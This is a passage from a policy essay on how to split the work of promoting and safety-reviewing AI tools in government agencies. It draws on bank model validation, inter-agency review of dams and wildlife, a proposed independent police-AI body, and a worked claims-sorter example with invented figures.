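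NASA returned the capsule empty against the programme's interests, which shows that it could still make a cautious decision. But a separate reporting line helps less when the whole organisation wants the same thing, as NASA wanted a second vehicle. The arrangement also needs upkeep. NASA says that its outside safety panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

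### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate their losses. The people who build a model usually want to see it used, so American regulators look for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who can get the model changed. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. Reviewers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. M-25-21 gives its reviewer some independence but doesn't guarantee expertise or standing.

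Validators examine a model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its output with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, for instance, about 2 per cent should have defaulted. After the model goes into use, the bank keeps monitoring it in case conditions change. Internal auditors, where involved, generally judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it.

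These rules are less strict than their reputation suggests. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank tells those affected about the model's limitations and restricts its use or monitors it more closely. The regulators say good validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

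It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, though KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both. A government could apply effective challenge to a claims sorter that uses ordinary statistics, but applying it to a chatbot would go beyond what the banks' own regulators have worked out.

Bank executives also have a financial reason to listen to the validators, because the bank loses money on its loans if a lending model is wrong. When an agency's claims sorter is wrong, most of the loss falls on claimants. An agency that copied the banks' procedures might therefore benefit less from them, unless it also had to bear some of the cost of its errors, for example by paying interest on benefits it had wrongly delayed.

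### The case for a body with standing to refuse

The most demanding recent proposal comes from research on policing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) start by distinguishing single-task tools from general-purpose models. Developers build a face-matching system for one task, so they can measure how often it is wrong. A general-purpose model will attempt any task described in a prompt, and much of what it writes has no agreed correct answer. Like the hiring officials in Kupor's memo, an officer who properly checks the model's summaries saves little time.

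Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and evidence for particular police tasks. An independent body would develop that evidence and decide when it was sufficient. It would need concentrated expertise, legal power over deployment, and enough openness for outsiders to check its work. It would keep that power after launch, because a vendor's update can change how a model behaves.

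They argue for independence because vendors want sales, police forces are under pressure to be more productive, and governments have promised savings from AI. Without "an actor with the standing to say no", they expect a regime that "safety-washes" decisions made for other reasons. The body would have to be independent of the parts of government that have committed themselves politically to those savings, so a central AI office with an uptake target could not house it.

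They also dismiss expert evaluation as a present safeguard, because nobody yet has the methods or experience to evaluate these models in use. Their proposed body would start with the same problem. They answer that a permanent institution could build up the knowledge, and that this won't happen if forces deploy first. But it's unclear how the body would learn how a model behaves in real police work while deployment is paused. It would probably have to run models on closed cases, or alongside officers who never see the output.

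They may also apply the argument too widely, because they would treat any system containing a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. If a model only sorts claims into two queues, testers can mark its answers right or wrong even if nobody can explain how the model reached them. The case for a pause is much stronger for tools that write summaries and assessments.

### What happens when one agency presses another

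A government can leave the decision with the agency that wants a tool and have an outside agency press it to take safety seriously. Biber calls the outside agency a lobbyist if it can only comment, and a regulator if its conclusions are binding.

His main example of lobbying is dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric projects and for a long time put quick approval first. In 1986 Congress required it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, found that FERC then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

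Two other studies support the idea that the law mattered. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) examined 933 recommendations on 72 projects and found that the 1986 law substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* examined nearly 500 licences issued from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences.

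So an adviser without a veto can change decisions, at least when the law requires the other agency to take the advice seriously. M-25-21 requires only that the person accepting the risk see the reviewer's comments. Requiring a public answer to each objection would add little work and might achieve much more. But DeShazo and Freeman's statistics don't account for the effect of lawsuits, and an official comment can help someone win a case against the agency that ignored it. Biber also cites evidence that agencies avoid criticising one another when doing so would be politically damaging.

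Binding review can achieve more. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service checks whether other agencies' projects would put a species at risk of extinction, and members of the public can sue if it does this badly. After lawsuits over the northern spotted owl, the Forest Service cut timber production sharply and spent more on wildlife. In other cases, where there was less outside pressure, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave way to politicians. The right to sue seems to have mattered at least as much as the formal power to object. Claimants can't use such a right if they never learn that AI affected their claim, and M-25-21 dropped the duty to tell them.

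Congress has sometimes taken decisions away from agencies. Since 1964 only Congress has been able to create or abolish a protected wilderness area, partly because critics thought the Forest Service favored timber production too heavily. A legislature could likewise decide whether agencies may ever use AI to refuse benefit claims. Legislatures have time for only a few such decisions, so this approach would suit uses that no official should be free to approve.

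### The case against splitting

A separate reviewer knows less about the work. Caseworkers know, for example, that a certain clinic always sends its records late, or that claimants with one rare illness tend to describe it as another. The reviewer has to learn this from them, and they may be reluctant to help someone who could take away their tool.

Biber sees good reasons for some splits but thinks they will be useful only in a limited range of cases, because many goals depend on each other. He writes that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need a coordinator, who would then face all the old conflicts. In an AI office, the people who buy a tool have to write the testing rights into the contract. If the testers work elsewhere and see the contract too late, the vendor may not have to show them anything. A split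 may also make vendors answer the same questions twice.

Several reviewers with vetoes can stop a project. Biber describes how the Port of Oakland in California wanted to dredge San Francisco Bay to expand, but years of environmental reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how it could. The legal scholar Robert Kagan put much of the blame on the number of agencies that each had a veto and a single goal. A reviewer with no stake in a tool's benefits is also likely to be as overcautious as the nervous office described earlier.

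Some agencies may also have too few people to staff a separate review team. Langevin reports that 317,000 people left the US federal workforce in 2025, and that the government cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its basic AI procedures. If an agency has three people who understand AI, splitting them into two teams could leave neither team able to do its job.

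Relins and Birks draw a different conclusion from the same shortage. Because so few people can evaluate these models, they want to pool those people in one place. The two positions are compatible, since a shortage of experts is a reason for agencies to share a reviewer rather than each have their own.

### The claims sorter under three arrangements

The claims sorter from the earlier example shows what each arrangement might catch. The figures are invented. The division receives 10,000 valid claims a month, and each now takes 60 days. With the sorter, claims take 30 days in the quick queue and 90 in the slow queue. The sorter wrongly puts 10 per cent of valid claims in the slow queue, so the average wait falls to 36 days.

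It has three faults. First, it sends 40 per cent of valid claims for rare conditions to the slow queue, where caseworkers expect weak claims and wrongly refuse a quarter of these valid ones. With 200 valid claims for rare conditions a month, 20 people a month lose benefits they are owed. Second, it misreads badly scanned medical records, which another agency discovered last year. Third, some months after launch, the vendor will release an update that raises the overall error rate from 10 to 15 per cent.

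| | Paired measures in one office | Agency reviewer with a separate budget | Central body that can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions | Missed | Caught before launch | Probably missed |
| Bad scans | Missed | Probably missed | Caught before launch |
| Vendor's update | Caught within three months | Caught within a month | Caught before release, if the vendor declares it |
| Extra time before launch | None | Six weeks | Six months |
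| Claimants who apply during the delay | None | 15,000 | 60,000 |

Under paired measures, the office gets no credit for uptake if an outside sample, taken every three months, finds more than 12 per cent of valid claims in the slow queue. The sorter passes because it puts 10 per cent there. Rare conditions make up only 2 per cent of valid claims, so even a very high error rate among them barely affects the total. The sample does reveal the effect of the vendor's update, because the update makes the sorter worse for everybody.

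The agency's own reviewer has the time and the local knowledge to break the results down by condition. Of the 3,000 valid claims in her test set, 60 are for rare conditions, and the sorter misplaced 24 of those 60. She can refuse to pass the tool until the division sends rare-condition claims straight to a caseworker. But her test set contains few bad scans, and she hasn't heard about the other agency's trouble with them.

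The central body reviews tools for the whole government, so it has heard about the sorter. Its staff don't know that this agency files rare conditions under "other", so they overlook the group the sorter handles worst. Four of the six months pass before anyone opens the file.

Each claimant who applies during a delay waits an average of 24 days longer than with the sorter. A six-week delay may be justified to spare 20 people a month a wrongful refusal, or 480 people over two years. A six-month delay is much harder to justify for this tool, though the central body's work on scans would also protect claimants at other agencies.

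The division could avoid most of the delay with a limited launch, as the banks' rules allow. It could use the sorter only to speed up claims that look strong and leave the rest in their old place in line until the review was over. Nobody with a valid claim would then wait longer than before. The remaining risk would be paying some claims that the agency should have refused.

### Which conditions favour which arrangement?

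How far to split the jobs depends on how severe the harm is and how easily an agency can undo it. If an office assistant writes a bad summary of a meeting, someone can correct it the next day, and paired measures should be enough. A wrongly delayed benefit is worse, but the agency can pay it later, so a reviewer inside the agency with her own budget is probably the best fit. A mistaken arrest or an air strike on the wrong building can't be undone, so the case for an outside body with the power to refuse is much stronger, even if it causes some delay.

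*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes to classify uses in a similar way, by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of errors. Stricter controls, including independent review or suspension, would start automatically after a preset trigger, such as a certain pattern of incidents. Nobody has tested the scheme, but automatic triggers are attractive because otherwise an official who wants to keep a tool would have to decide when to suspend it.

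Any such sorting can go wrong, since the stakes depend on how people use the output. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident report summary, which seems like a clerical convenience but carries higher stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Someone other than the promoter should assign the category, and somebody should check it again once the tool is in use.

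The size of a government and its departments matters because experts are scarce. Suppose a government has thirty people who can test AI properly, each working 44 weeks a year, and each review takes one person six weeks. Together they can complete 220 reviews a year. US agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, so a central body of that size would need about two years to review each use once, not counting updates. It could review the most dangerous uses itself and spot-check the rest. A large department that runs hospitals can afford its own reviewer, but a small agency would do better to borrow one from the centre. In a small country, one shared body may be the only realistic way to have an independent reviewer.

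Finally, whether to split the jobs depends on how well safety can be measured. Where errors are easy to count, as with a tool that reads postcodes, a government can report the error rate beside the uptake figure and keep both jobs in one office. Where errors are hard to count, uptake will dominate the office's decisions, and Biber's analysis supports giving safety to people who have no other goal. But it is then also hard to tell whether those people are doing a good job. They could approve everything, or refuse everything, for years before anybody noticed. A separate reviewer of such tools should therefore publish her reasons for each decision, and an outside auditor should occasionally repeat a few of her reviews from scratch.
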